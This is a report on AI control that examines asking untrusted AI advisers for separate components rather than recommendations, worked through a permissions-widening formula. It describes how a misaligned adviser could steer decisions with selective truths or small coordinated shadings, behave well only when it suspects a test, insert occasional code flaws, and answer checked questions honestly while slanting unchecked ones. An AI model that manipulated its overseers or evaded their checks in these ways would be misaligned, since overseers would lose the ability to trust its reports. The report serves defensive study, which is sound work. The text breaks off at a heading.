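# Asking AI Systems for Components Rather Than Conclusions to Resist Strategic Manipulation

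## Components, conclusions and the rule that combines them

Asking an AI system for components rather than conclusions is a way to take advice from a system that may be working against the person it advises. The person asks for the separate numbers or facts that the decision depends on, rather than a recommendation, and combines them where the system cannot see. The practice belongs to what AI safety researchers call AI control, the effort to get useful work safely out of capable and possibly untrustworthy systems. It also borrows from older work in economics and psychology on how to question people who have a stake in the answer.

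### Reasonable answers from a system of unknown aims

In this report, the overseer is the person or institution that asks the questions and makes the decision, and the adviser is the AI system that answers. An adviser is misaligned if its aims conflict with the overseer's. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) defines the term in much the same way, as acting autonomously toward a goal contrary to that of the system's developers or users. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues) defines it by its effect on decisions, and calls a system misaligned if its outputs systematically steer decisions toward outcomes nobody on the human side intended.

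Steering means choosing answers for their effect on the decision rather than for their truth. Bengio and colleagues contrast a system that honestly predicts the consequences of an action with one that makes predictions to influence what happens. The two would give the same answer to most questions, so a good record on ordinary questions gives the overseer little evidence about the one question where their answers would differ.

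Saying that an AI system has "aims" need not imply that it has an inner life. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, by Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), an AI system's preferences can be read as only a shorthand for coherent choices. If its answers reliably favor one result, an analyst can model it as if it wanted that result. In mechanism design, a mechanism is a set of rules that fixes what agents may report and what follows from each report. The paper's framework assumes a designer who knows neither what the AI system prefers nor what it can do.

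Overseers are learning less from reading what an AI system writes. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a growing concern at the AI company Anthropic that models do more of their thinking without putting it into words; one recent model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems that way. Asking the system about itself may not help either. In one stylised case that Bergemann and colleagues solve, where the more capable models are also more biased, the designer gains nothing by asking and does best to fix a single set of permissions for every type of model.

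The remaining hope is that a sensible person would notice bad advice, and the early evidence was mildly encouraging. In Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024), researchers told models to push people toward wrong answers in fictional business decisions. Only the most aggressive version had a statistically significant effect, and it made people suspicious.

Later experiments are less comforting. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people worked through hypothetical choices while talking to an AI agent. Each choice had one good option and three harmful ones. In scenarios about personal conflicts, people moved to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases when the agent had a hidden objective, compared with 12.8% when it had none. In financial scenarios, they did so in around 60% of cases when the agent had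 a hidden objective. The paper gives both 28.3% and 35.8% for the neutral agent in those scenarios, but the gap is wide with either figure. At least three in four participants rated the agents with hidden objectives as helpful. People moved to harmful options about as often when an agent had only a hidden objective as when it was also given a list of psychological tactics.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger set of studies and comes closer to the problem of answers that sound reasonable. Its nine studies, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, compared two versions of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with a set of one-sided information cards. Both versions had a covert goal. The researchers told one to use manipulative tactics and the other not to invent misinformation or deceive. On public policy,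 the restrained version changed opinions and petition-signing more than the cards did, and the researchers detected no difference between it and the manipulative one. In finance, the two were equally good at reversing people's views and getting them to stake bonus money, but the manipulative one did more to strengthen views people already held. On health, the restrained version strengthened people's existing leanings less than the cards did.

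Only 8.8% of the restrained model's replies on public policy contained any of the eight manipulative cues that Akbulut and colleagues looked for, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency, so an overseer scanning for those cues would have passed the rest. In all of these experiments the researchers supplied the hidden aim, so the results are evidence about how people respond to steering and don't show how many advisers in use today are misaligned.

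An adviser can steer a decision without saying anything false. Dassanayake and colleagues distinguish explicit deception, which makes false claims, from implicit deception, which leaves out contrary evidence. They also identify an AI company's decisions about access as a likely target, because a misaligned system inside the company has reason to seek wider access. The system might earn credibility through useful work, then present its requests for access as necessary to speed up that work.

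### One decision, asked two ways

Take a decision of that kind. An overseer runs an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, and it currently has to stop for approval before certain actions. Should the overseer widen its permissions? Wider permissions save staff time. They also raise the chance that the agent does something damaging before anyone notices. The overseer settles on a formula:

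R = (h × v) / (p × u × L)

For an average task, R is the value of the time saved divided by the expected loss. It is calculated from five numbers. If R exceeds 1, the gain is larger than the expected loss, and the overseer widens the permissions.

| Symbol | Question | Honest figure | A higher answer makes R |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | How many hours would wider permissions save per task? | 0.5 | larger |
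| v | What is an hour worth? | $60 | larger |
| p | What is the chance of an incident on one task? | 0.002 | smaller |
| u | What share of incidents would nobody catch? | 0.4 | smaller |
| L | What does an uncaught incident cost? | $50,000 | smaller |

With the honest figures, the gain is 0.5 × $60 = $30 per task and the expected loss is 0.002 × 0.4 × $50,000 = $40, so R is 0.75 and the answer is no. Over a thousand tasks, the overseer would save $30,000 of staff time but should expect two incidents. On average, 0.8 of these would slip through, at a cost of $40,000.

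The judgment "do not widen" is the conclusion. Each of the five numbers is a component, meaning a number or fact that is used in the decision but is not meant to settle it alone. The formula and the threshold of 1 make up the combining rule, the procedure that turns components into a conclusion. A component's weight is how much, and in which direction, it moves the conclusion under that rule. The last column of the table gives the directions.

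Anthropic made a decision like this in August 2026, when it changed the default in Claude Code, its coding agent, so that an automated check reviews the agent's actions instead of a user approving them one by one. Part of the case for the change in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) concerns u in the formula. Users had been approving 97% of permission prompts. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, a research vendor replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and the automated check caught 89%.

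Those results correspond loosely to u values of about 0.86 for human review and 0.11 for the automated check. With the example's other four figures unchanged, R would be roughly 0.35 with human review and 2.7 with the automated check. A planted command differs from an incident in ordinary work, and Anthropic was reporting on its own product. Still, one component can determine the decision, and the party best placed to supply it may well have an interest in the result.

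Suppose the overseer has an adviser that favours wider permissions whatever the consequences. The adviser might be the same agent or another copy of the same model.

The overseer could ask the adviser directly, "Should we widen permissions?" A single false answer, "yes", would then be enough to mislead the overseer. The adviser could even support that answer using only true statements. It could say that the agent would save half an hour on every task, worth $30, that 998 out of a thousand tasks would pass without incident, and that existing checks would catch most incidents. These claims all follow from the honest figures, but the recommendation is still wrong because the adviser left out the $50,000.

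The overseer could instead ask the five questions in the table and do the arithmetic alone. The adviser then makes no recommendation and can't choose which considerations to leave out, since the overseer has already decided that L belongs in the sum. To get a "yes", the adviser has to misstate at least one specific quantity. A big enough lie in the right direction about any of the five would push R past 1, but the adviser might prefer to shade several answers at once, moving each away from its true estimate by an amount that could pass for honest error.

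The overseer also has to write the combining rule. This one is crude because it assumes a caught incident costs nothing and leaves out the possibility of a single disaster that would far outweigh all the savings. A bad rule gives a bad decision even when all five answers are true. If the overseer asks the adviser to draft the rule, the adviser is again answering most of the original question, only one step earlier.

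### Three things "asking for components" can mean

The phrase covers three practices, and an overseer can adopt any of them without the others.

The mildest version is to withhold only the final question. The overseer asks for h, v, p, u and L but never asks whether to widen permissions, and keeps nothing secret. A tax return works this way. The form asks for income and deductions, but the rates are public, so the taxpayer knows whether each entry raises or lowers the bill. An adviser in that position cannot make a recommendation, but it still knows how each answer affects the decision. Narrow questions alone therefore do not prevent steering. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found models that knowingly gave a wrong one-word label because of how the label would be used.

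An overseer can go further and hide the combining rule. This is a form of concealment, which means keeping the adviser from knowing the rule, the purpose of a question, or whether the overseer will use the answer. In the example, the overseer might conceal only the threshold, the whole formula, or the fact that the questions relate to permissions. The last would be hard to hide, because one of the questions asks what share of an agent's incidents nobody would catch. An overseer who hides the rule could still ask the final question, requesting a recommendation along with the five numbers and then discarding the recommendation without telling the adviser.

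The remaining practice is to give each question to a separate model or a separate instance, which is one running copy of a model that can't see the other copies' conversations. One copy estimates the chance of an incident, another estimates the cost, and no respondent sees the full set. This practice doesn't require secrecy, since the overseer could show all five copies the complete formula and ask each for a single input. Separation prevents the copies from coordinating directly, so one answer can no longer be adjusted to make up for another. Copies of one model may still share an aim and bias their answers in the same direction without communicating, which is a reason to use different models where the overseer has them.

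A strict version of the scheme asks respondents for components rather than a recommendation, keeps the respondents separate, and conceals the formula that combines their answers. It helps to distinguish these three measures because one can fail without the others. If the formula leaks, for example, the respondents are still separate and still aren't asked for a recommendation.

### What the practice is supposed to achieve

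People offer three reasons for asking for components rather than a conclusion. The most ambitious is concealment. An adviser that does not know how its answers combine cannot tell which false answer would produce the result it favours, so it has less to gain from lying. The second is that the overseer can check answers one by one. A claimed incident rate can be compared with the incident log, but there is no log for checking "yes, widen them". The third is that an overseer who fixes the rule in advance can also limit how far any answer moves the decision. In *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025), the designer does this by controlling how many cases an AI system's report can affect.

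The strength of these reasons depends on three questions. Can an adviser who doesn't know the rule still expect to gain from a false answer? Can a capable model work out the rule, or the purpose behind it, from the questions it is asked? Is a conclusion assembled from separate answers as accurate as one that a good adviser would reach by considering the matter as a whole? If a model works out the rule, concealment fails, but the reasons based on checking and limits still hold. A loss of accuracy counts against the practice whichever reason the overseer had for adopting it, even if the adviser was honest.

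## The case for concealing how answers are combined

An adviser that can't tell which way its answer will push the conclusion doesn't know whether a lie will help or hurt it. If a lie is as likely to hurt as to help, and by the same amount, the adviser gains nothing on average by lying and still risks being caught.

The adviser could respond by lying more widely. Suppose an overseer splits a job into 100 pieces, only one of which matters to the adviser, and checks five at random, catching any that are false. An adviser that knows which piece matters falsifies only that one and has a 5% chance of being caught. An adviser that doesn't know has to guess. If it falsifies 30 pieces, it has a 30% chance of hitting the right one but an 84% chance of being caught. Concealment needn't be perfect to help. An adviser that knew only that the right piece was one of ten would have to falsify all ten to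 be sure of hitting it, and five checks would then catch it about 42% of the time.

### Hiding the purpose of the work

People who misuse AI models already exploit the models' ignorance of what a task is for. A model that would refuse a harmful job may do it when it is split into small parts that don't reveal its purpose. A 2025 proposal would use the same method for safety. Alignment research tries to give AI systems the aims people intend, and a misaligned model has a reason to sabotage it. The overseer would therefore give the model pieces of this research that don't look like alignment research, and would carefully check a sample of them to deter random sabotage.

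The proposal's example is a program that screens AI output for manipulation before any person reads it. Asking a model to write the whole program would reveal the program's purpose, but asking for one routine component might not. More capable models would also write better components, so progress in AI would help the overseer, at least until the models became equally good at inferring that purpose.

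The proposal is one tactic for getting more work out of models that may be misaligned, not a complete strategy for making AI safe. Its author concedes that some alignment work can't be split this way because the pieces would still be recognisable. Critics expect that work to be the hard part, where an overseer would most want a capable model's help.

### Earlier work on oracles and collusion

The worry that an AI's answers could steer people is older than today's language models. *Thinking inside the box*, a 2012 article, examined the "Oracle AI", a system that only answers questions, and found that even this was difficult to control. Such a system still affects the world through the people who read its answers.

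Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a way to cut that link. Their "counterfactual oracle" answers a question and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. Usually it receives no reward. Occasionally, at random, the answer is hidden from people and goes to an automated system, which waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. One suitable reward is −(F − o)², where F is the true value and o is the oracle's answer. The oracle maximises this on average by reporting its expectation of F. It can earn a reward only when nobody reads the answer, so it has nothing to gain from influencing a reader.

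A drawback of this design is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its prediction, which may differ from what happens when somebody does. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When investors could see a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure, so a company that would have earned 6, and was predicted to earn 6, would earn 7.8 instead. The network's error fell to zero for predictions investors couldn't see, but not for those they could.

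Some of the five components in the permissions example would also be hard to score. An automated system could check a predicted incident rate, p, against next month's log, but not u, the share of incidents that nobody catches, because those incidents aren't in the log. The argument also assumes that the oracle cares about its reward. An adviser that cares directly about getting wider permissions could still lie, since people read most of its answers.

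Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, took a different route and asked what would stop several untrusted systems from working together against the people who use them. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a later essay that restates the argument, lists six conditions that make collusion harder:

- many systems take part;
- the collusion fails unless all of them join in;
- the systems differ in their histories and objectives, and some work against others;
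- they can communicate only through narrow channels;
- each makes a single decision and sees little of what the others do;
- they don't share knowledge of the circumstances that matter for strategy.

Drexler argues that good engineering tends to produce these conditions anyway. A developer who wants reliable answers will use several competing systems and have other systems criticise the results. The developer can also train a model on what the task requires, leaving out much about the model's general situation, and then run that fixed model on each problem with no memory of earlier ones.

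Most of the list concerns separation and diversity, and only the last two conditions have much to do with concealment. Five copies of one model, each supplying one number for the permissions formula, would do badly on the list because they are few and alike. They also don't need to collude, since the copy asked about hours could push R past 1 by itself if it overstated them by slightly more than a third. Separating the copies wouldn't prevent this, but hiding from that copy whether a higher number raises or lowers R might.

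Some critics reject the argument even for large and varied groups. They say that if the systems are much more capable than their overseer and would all do better by cooperating, they will probably find a way to cooperate that the overseer didn't foresee. Drexler's argument requires only that some arrangements can prevent collusion, and he doesn't argue that every collection of systems will do so.

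### Tests that look like the real task

The closest formal support for concealment comes from economics. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, study an overseer deciding whether to deploy an AI system, meaning to put it to work on a real task. The system may be aligned or misaligned, and the overseer can't tell which. Nor can the overseer punish it or restrict what it does once deployed. The task allows a good action and a bad one, with these payoffs:

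| Outcome | Overseer | Aligned system | Misaligned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overseer doesn't deploy the system | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good action on the real task | G | G | −1 |
| Bad action on the real task | −1 | −1 | R |

G is the benefit of a good action relative to the harm of a bad one. R here is the misalignment parameter, which measures how much a misaligned system gains from the bad action. It is unrelated to the ratio R in the permissions example. The −1 in the last column reflects a deliberately pessimistic assumption that a misaligned system would rather sit unused than behave well. If it preferred behaving well, the overseer could get it to take the good action always or almost always.

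Before deciding, the overseer runs N tests. Each test looks exactly like the real task, and the system remembers nothing from one to the next. The overseer can arrange this by running identical copies or resetting the system after each test. Economists call such forgetting imperfect recall, and *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) cites testing AI agents in simulated environments as one reason to study it.

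The system knows how many tests there are and what result will lead to deployment, but not whether the task in front of it is a test. A misaligned system therefore can't behave well in the tests and badly afterwards. It has to take the good action with the same probability, q, on every task.

Suppose the overseer deploys the system only if it takes the good action in all N tests. A misaligned system passes with probability qᴺ. Once deployed, it can expect R(1 − q) − q, which is the same as R − (R + 1)q. It therefore chooses q to maximise

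qᴺ × [R − (R + 1)q]

and the best choice is

q = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1).

If the misalignment parameter is 3, the second fraction is 3/4, and q approaches but can't exceed 3/4 as the number of tests grows. At q = 3/4, a deployed system gains 3 a quarter of the time and loses 1 otherwise, for an average of zero. If it behaved any better, it would be worse off than if it had failed the tests.

| Number of tests | Chance of the good action each time | Chance of passing every test |
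|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 56% | 18% |
| 10 | 68% | 2% |

The last column shows what Chen and colleagues call the screening effect. An aligned system always takes the good action, so a single bad action exposes a misaligned system, and more tests give it more chances to take one. The middle column shows the disciplining effect. A misaligned system that passes every test still behaves well much of the time, because it can't tell that the tests are over.

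If G is 1, the overseer breaks even on a misaligned system that takes the good action half the time. The system will take it up to 3/4 of the time, so the overseer can gain from using it despite its misalignment. To do this, the overseer lowers the pass mark to slightly below 3/4 and deploys any system that takes the good action at least that often in a large number of tests. A system that aims below the mark will almost certainly fail and one that aims above it will almost certainly pass, so a misaligned system will aim just above it. The overseer can then expect close to 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 1 = 0.5 from it, compared with 1 from an aligned system.

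If aligned and misaligned systems are equally likely, the overseer expects about 0.75 overall. Requiring a perfect record over many tests would screen out nearly every misaligned system but yield only 0.5, because half the time there would be nothing to deploy. Deploying without tests would yield zero on average, since a misaligned system would then always take the bad action.

These figures hold only if good and bad actions matter equally. If a bad action does ten times as much harm as a good one does good, G is 0.1 and the overseer needs good behaviour about 91% of the time to break even. No pass mark will get a misaligned system with a parameter of 3 to behave well that often, so the overseer can only try to screen it out. This is probably the more realistic case when the harm would be serious.

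### Clues, promises and tasks nobody can mark

Chen and colleagues show that screening can still work even though a capable system might pick up hints about whether a task is real. If every clue that might appear in the real task also appears in tests with some minimum frequency, enough tests will almost surely expose a misaligned system. If the system behaved well more than 3/4 of the time after every possible clue, it would lose by being deployed, so after at least one clue it must take the bad action at least a quarter of the time. That clue will keep appearing in the tests, and eventually the system will take the bad action during one of them. The guarantee covers only screening, so the overseer can't also count on the extra value from disciplining.

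Screening can fail when some clue appears only in real use. Chen and colleagues also work out a case in which the system sees either proof of whether it is in a test or in real use, or nothing useful. With a misalignment parameter of 3, screening still works in the long run if such proof appears in fewer than a quarter of real tasks. Above a quarter, once there are enough tests, the system's best strategy is to behave perfectly unless it has proof that it is in real use. It then passes every test, however many more the overseer adds. If proof appears in 30% of real tasks, it takes the bad action in that 30%.

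*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) applies the model to a coding assistant that faces 1,000 tests and then 10,000 real uses. The company deploys it only if the tests reveal no deliberately insecure code. In this version, a misaligned assistant is indifferent to behaving well. If it can't tell tests from real use, its best plan is to insert a flaw about once in a thousand tasks. It then has a 37% chance of passing and, if it passes, inserts about ten flaws. If it can always tell the difference, it is certain to pass and can sabotage all 10,000 uses.

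The overseer's ability to commit also matters. Under the lower pass mark, the overseer must refuse to deploy a system that fails, even though a misaligned system held to nearly 3/4 would be worth deploying. An overseer who can't commit to refusing will be tempted to deploy it anyway. If the system foresees this and expects to be deployed whatever its test results, it has no reason to behave well.

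Without commitment, the equilibrium is the point where the overseer gains nothing by deploying a system known to be misaligned. With G = 1, a misaligned system then takes the good action only half the time, and its expected value falls from 0.5 to 0. Screening is still useful, and with these numbers two tests are enough to reach the new equilibrium. Bergemann and colleagues also assume that the designer can commit to a mechanism, which is a strong assumption for an AI company under pressure to release a product.

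The tests work here because the system forgets them. Chen and colleagues also consider a system that remembers every test but doesn't know how many there will be, because the overseer chooses the number at random. With commitment, this works as well as imperfect recall when the possible number of tests is large. Without commitment, the tests are useless. Once the system has passed the largest possible number of tests, it knows the next task must be real and takes the bad action. An overseer who foresees this won't deploy at that point unless deployment already looked worthwhile before any tests. The same reasoning applies to the task before, and so on back to the start.

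The method also needs tasks that the overseer can imitate convincingly and mark correctly. Chen and colleagues suggest that the proof of a mathematical conjecture is easy to check, but doubt that work involving long-term planning is. Kovařík and colleagues consider a case where marking fails because the misaligned system has a third option, which serves its own ends and which the evaluator can't distinguish from good behaviour. The system then never behaves well. A deliberately skewed estimate of what an incident would cost might be such an option.

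All of this supports hiding whether an answer counts, not how answers are combined. The misaligned system in the model knows which action serves it and holds back only because it might be in a test. An adviser facing a hidden formula knows that its answers probably count but not which answer would serve it. The hidden formula alone gives it no reason to suspect that a particular question is a test.

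An overseer who wants the protection Chen and colleagues describe would have to add the traps. In the permissions example, the overseer could ask fresh copies of the adviser for the incident rates in many past periods, with the dates removed and the true rates already in the log, and mix in the one question that matters. This would work just as well if the adviser knew the whole formula.

### A figure that could count either way

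Hiding the formula helps most when a component's direction is unclear, which is true of few components in the permissions example. Anyone can guess without seeing the formula that a higher chance of an incident counts against wider permissions. The direction is less obvious for hours of human review. Suppose the overseer asks, "How many hours of human review does a typical task get?", and the honest answer is 0.5.

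The overseer might count review as time that wider permissions would save. The answer then replaces h in the formula, and a higher answer strengthens the case for widening permissions. But review is also a safeguard, so the overseer might instead take the hours saved from another source, leave h at 0.5, and use the answer to estimate how much protection would be lost without review. If u, the share of incidents nobody would catch, is 0.8 times the number of review hours, the honest answer again gives 0.4, but a higher answer now weakens the case.

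| Reported hours of review | Ratio if review is a cost | Ratio if review is a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.53 | 1.07 |
| 0.5 (honest) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 1.05 | 0.54 |

An adviser that wants the ratio above 1 should overstate the hours in one case and understate them in the other, but it can't tell from the question which case it is in. If the overseer counts review both ways, the two effects cancel and the ratio stays at 0.75 whatever the adviser reports.

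Even so, the adviser might guess which way to shift its figure and lie. The honest figure already leads to a "no", so it has nothing to lose by guessing wrong and would get the permissions if it guessed right. The risk in lying comes from the chance that the overseer will compare its answer with the reviewers' time records.

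## The case for checking answers one by one

An overseer who publishes the whole permissions formula can still test each component separately. An adviser that expects a false answer to be discovered has a reason to tell the truth, even if it knows exactly what the lie would achieve.

The strength of that reason depends on how well the overseer can check the answers. The overseer can compare some of the five components with records, but others are almost impossible to verify. Even a comparison that would expose a large lie may miss a small one.

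### What the overseer can compare an answer with

The overseer can check h, the hours saved, against timesheets, v, the value of an hour, against payroll, and p, the chance of an incident, against the incident log. The log can't establish u, the chance that an incident goes uncaught, but the overseer can estimate it by planting harmless incidents and counting how many are missed, much as the research vendor did with dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. L, the cost of an uncaught incident, is the hardest to check because the overseer may know of only a few such incidents, and the next one may be very different.

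Even checking answers against the log is slow when incidents are rare. Suppose the adviser reports p as 0.0015 instead of 0.002. If the other four answers are honest, this lie brings R to the threshold of 1. A test that catches the lie 90% of the time and wrongly accuses an honest adviser 5% of the time would need about 59,000 logged tasks.

Other answers are forecasts, and the overseer may not want to wait a year to score them. Arun, in *Recursive forecasting*, proposes a chain of shorter forecasts. To predict an election, the overseer asks the model in October who will win, in September what it will answer in October, and in August what it will answer in September. The overseer scores each answer against the next one, and the last against the election result. The scheme requires a trustworthy final result, forecasts that don't change the outcome, and a model that believes the scoring will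 happen. Arun designed it for models that care mainly about scoring well soon, so it would do little to restrain an adviser that cares about the permissions themselves.

The overseer can also compare answers with one another, without knowing the truth about any of them. The laws of probability require that

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

Let A be an incident on a task and B be nobody catching it. If the adviser's honest estimates are 0.002 for A and 0.4 for B given A, a separate copy asked for the chance of an uncaught incident should answer about 0.002 × 0.4 = 0.0008. Suppose instead that every copy divides its true estimate by 1.2. Two copies report 0.00167 and 0.333, which multiply to 0.00056, but the copy answering the joint question reports 0.00067. These results differ by a factor of 1.2, which the overseer can detect without a log.

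A careful adviser would avoid this by dividing the joint figure by 1.44. Coherence tests catch lies that the adviser hasn't thought through, but an adviser that answers every question as if the same false picture of the world were true will pass them all.

Asking different models the same question makes a misleading picture harder to maintain. If their answers differ widely, the overseer knows that at least one is wrong, though not which. Agreement is weaker evidence, because models trained in similar ways on similar data may share a mistake or a preference.

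### Scoring an answer so that honesty pays

A check deters lying only if something the adviser cares about depends on the result. A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a reward or penalty. The rule is strictly proper if a forecaster gets its best expected score only by reporting what it believes. The squared penalty in the counterfactual oracle design worked this way, and its version for probabilities is called the Brier score.

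At the honest incident rate, a batch of 110 tasks has about a 20% chance of at least one incident. Suppose the adviser believes this and the overseer asks for the probability. The penalty is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which is 1 if there is an incident and 0 otherwise.

| Reported chance | Penalty if there is an incident | Penalty if there is none | Average penalty |
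|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| 20% (honest) | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

Some reasonable-looking penalties lack this property. If the overseer used the plain distance instead of its square, the average penalty would be 0.32 for an honest report of 20% and only 0.20 for a report of 0%, so the adviser would do best to say that an incident couldn't happen.

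For a true belief p and a report r, the average Brier penalty is

p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The adviser can't avoid the first term, which reflects real uncertainty. The second is the penalty for lying, and it grows with the square of the lie's size. The penalty is 0.01 for misreporting by ten percentage points and 0.0001 for misreporting by one. An adviser that wants only a good score still does best by telling the truth, but one that stands to gain something else can tell small lies with almost no penalty.

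### When the scored answer also affects the decision

Even an adviser whose only goal is a good score can have a reason to mislead. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying with ordinary treatment and a 20% chance with extra care. The hospital asks an AI system to predict the death rate under each option, then chooses the option that looks better. It scores only the prediction for that option, since it never observes the outcome of the other.

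Patient outcomes are easier to predict when the death rate is 90% than when it is 20%. Under the logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, an honest forecast scores −0.33 on average in the first case and −0.50 in the second. The system therefore scores higher by claiming that extra care would raise the death rate above 90%. The hospital withholds the care, the patients die at the rate the system predicted, and nobody tests the false claim.

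As Hudson recounts, Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can ensure a decision maker always gets its preferred action from a single forecaster. A rule that favoured good outcomes could help, but the overseer would have to spell out how good every outcome is.

Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, found a way to restore the incentive. The decision maker chooses partly at random, so every option has some chance of being chosen, and gives more weight to scores from unlikely options. In a simple version, the overseer follows the forecast 95% of the time and does the opposite 5% of the time. It multiplies the score by 1/0.95 in the first case and by 20 in the second. The chance of taking an option and the weight on its score then cancel out, so the forecaster can't improve its expected score by changing the decision.

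The drawback is that the overseer sometimes has to do what it believes is wrong. In the permissions example, the loss would be small. Widening permissions loses $10 per task on average, so doing it on 50 tasks out of a thousand would cost about $500, and would also produce data on p. But a hospital could hardly withhold life-saving care by lottery, and an overseer that fears a catastrophe from wider permissions is in much the same position.

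Hudson avoids the lottery by using two or more forecasters and giving each its own score minus the average score of the others. If one steers the hospital toward a more predictable option, everyone's score rises equally and the gain cancels out. The hospital also acts on the most favourable forecast for each option. Suppose one forecaster claims a 95% death rate with extra care and another honestly forecasts 20%. The hospital provides the care, and the honest forecaster ends with a score of about 1.9 and the dishonest one with about −1.9. In a small simulated environment, Hudson found that training on this objective made forecasts more accurate and could remove manipulative behaviour a model had already learned. The proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities.

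All of these results concern forecasters that care about their scores but not about the decision. The adviser in the permissions example, however, wants wider permissions. If two copies of it understate the incident rate equally, each scores zero under Hudson's rule, the same as if both had been honest, and they also get the permissions. Either copy could raise its score by reporting the true rate instead, but the gain would be tiny if the lie were small.

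Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* considers an expert with a stake in the decision, such as the head of a company division who forecasts demand for a product the division hopes to develop. The company can make honesty the expert's best strategy by deducting from the expert's reward whatever the expert gains from the decision. This requires knowing how much the expert values each possible decision. If the company knows each value to within δ, the expert can gain at most 2δ by lying. For an AI system whose aims are unknown, δ could be very large. The overseer would also need to control a reward that the system values as much as what it gives up by answering honestly.

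Even a small stake in a decision can give an adviser a reason to misstate its confidence. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI agent that states its confidence before acting. The overseer approves the action if the stated confidence reaches a threshold. The agent receives a Brier score for its accuracy and a further reward for approved work. If some tasks honestly fall below the threshold, the agent can't simultaneously be as helpful as possible, report its confidence accurately and act without human approval on every task. It can do any two of these if a safer but less useful action is always available.

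With a sharp threshold, the agent gains by exaggerating whenever

value of approval > weight on accuracy × (threshold − true confidence)².

If a completely wrong forecast loses one point, an agent that is 80% confident but needs to report 90% for approval loses only 0.01 points on average by exaggerating. It benefits from exaggerating if approval is worth more than that. The penalty is even smaller for rare events, where reporting a probability of 0.002 as 0.0015 loses a quarter of a millionth of a point per task. Making approval gradual doesn't solve the problem, because any approval rule that depends on the report shifts the agent's best answer away from the truth.

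Lovén and colleagues also identify a weakness in ordinary accuracy audits. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a 95% chance of success, the other half have an 85% chance, and the overseer approves a task only if the agent reports at least a 90% chance. An agent that reports 90% for every task will pass the audit, because on average 90% of its tasks succeed. The overseer will then approve every task, including the 85% ones that the threshold was meant to stop.

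### Small lies in the same direction

The main objection to checking answers one by one is that the adviser can mislead with lies too small to stand out. Suppose it skews all five answers in the permissions example by a factor of 1.2. Half an hour saved becomes 36 minutes, and an hour's value rises from $60 to $72. The chance of an incident falls from 0.002 to 0.00167, the share of incidents that nobody catches from 40% to 33%, and the cost from $50,000 to about $41,700. None of these changes would look odd on its own, but together they multiply R by 1.2⁵, or about 2.49, and raise it from 0.75 to 1.87.

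Honest errors of the same size would change R much less, because some would cancel out. If each answer were off by a factor of 1.2 in a random direction, R would typically change by a factor of about 1.5. It would exceed 1 only if at least four of the five errors were in the direction of wider permissions, which has a 19% chance.

The adviser can change the decision by shading only two of the five answers by a factor of 1.2 each, since 0.75 × 1.44 = 1.08. If it shades all five, 6% each is enough. The decision is this easy to change because the honest ratio is close to the threshold. If R were 0.1, the adviser would have to shade every answer by a factor of nearly 1.6.

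The reply to this objection is that a lie too small to see in one answer will show up across many. Suppose an honest answer typically misses the truth by 0.3 on the scale of natural logarithms, so that it is about 35% too high or 26% too low. A shading of 1.2 is only 0.182 on that scale and disappears within the error on a single question. But honest errors tend to cancel as answers accumulate, while a constant shading doesn't. For a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 90% chance of detection, the number of questions needed is

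((1.645 + 1.282) × 0.3 / 0.182)² ≈ 23.2,

or 24 in practice. These must be resolved questions, meaning that the overseer knows the true answer to each.

The same calculation applies to the comparisons that don't need a known answer, if the errors are independent. Each comparison uses more answers, so the overseer needs more of them.

| Comparison | To detect shading of 1.2 | To detect shading of 1.06 |
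|---|---|---|
| Answer against the known truth | 24 questions | about 230 |
| Answer against that of an honest second model | 47 questions | about 450 |
| Joint probability against the product of its parts | 70 sets of three answers | about 680 |

The last column shows how quickly the number of observations needed rises as the exaggeration shrinks. Lovén and colleagues prove the corresponding result for reported probabilities away from 0 and 1, where the number needed grows with the inverse square of the exaggeration. An exaggeration half as large therefore requires four times as many observations.

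A model can fail the test without being dishonest, since it may sincerely overestimate how much time it saves. This hardly matters for the decision, because an overseer who finds that the model's answers are 20% too favourable can correct for that whatever the cause.

Both the test and the correction fail if the adviser can tell which questions the overseer will check. It can then answer all 24 resolved questions honestly and slant only its answers for u and L, the two components for which ordinary records provide the least evidence. R comes out at 1.08, and the adviser's record shows no errors. The adviser can therefore know the formula, but the overseer must still conceal which answers it will compare with the truth.

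### Flaws that nobody can find

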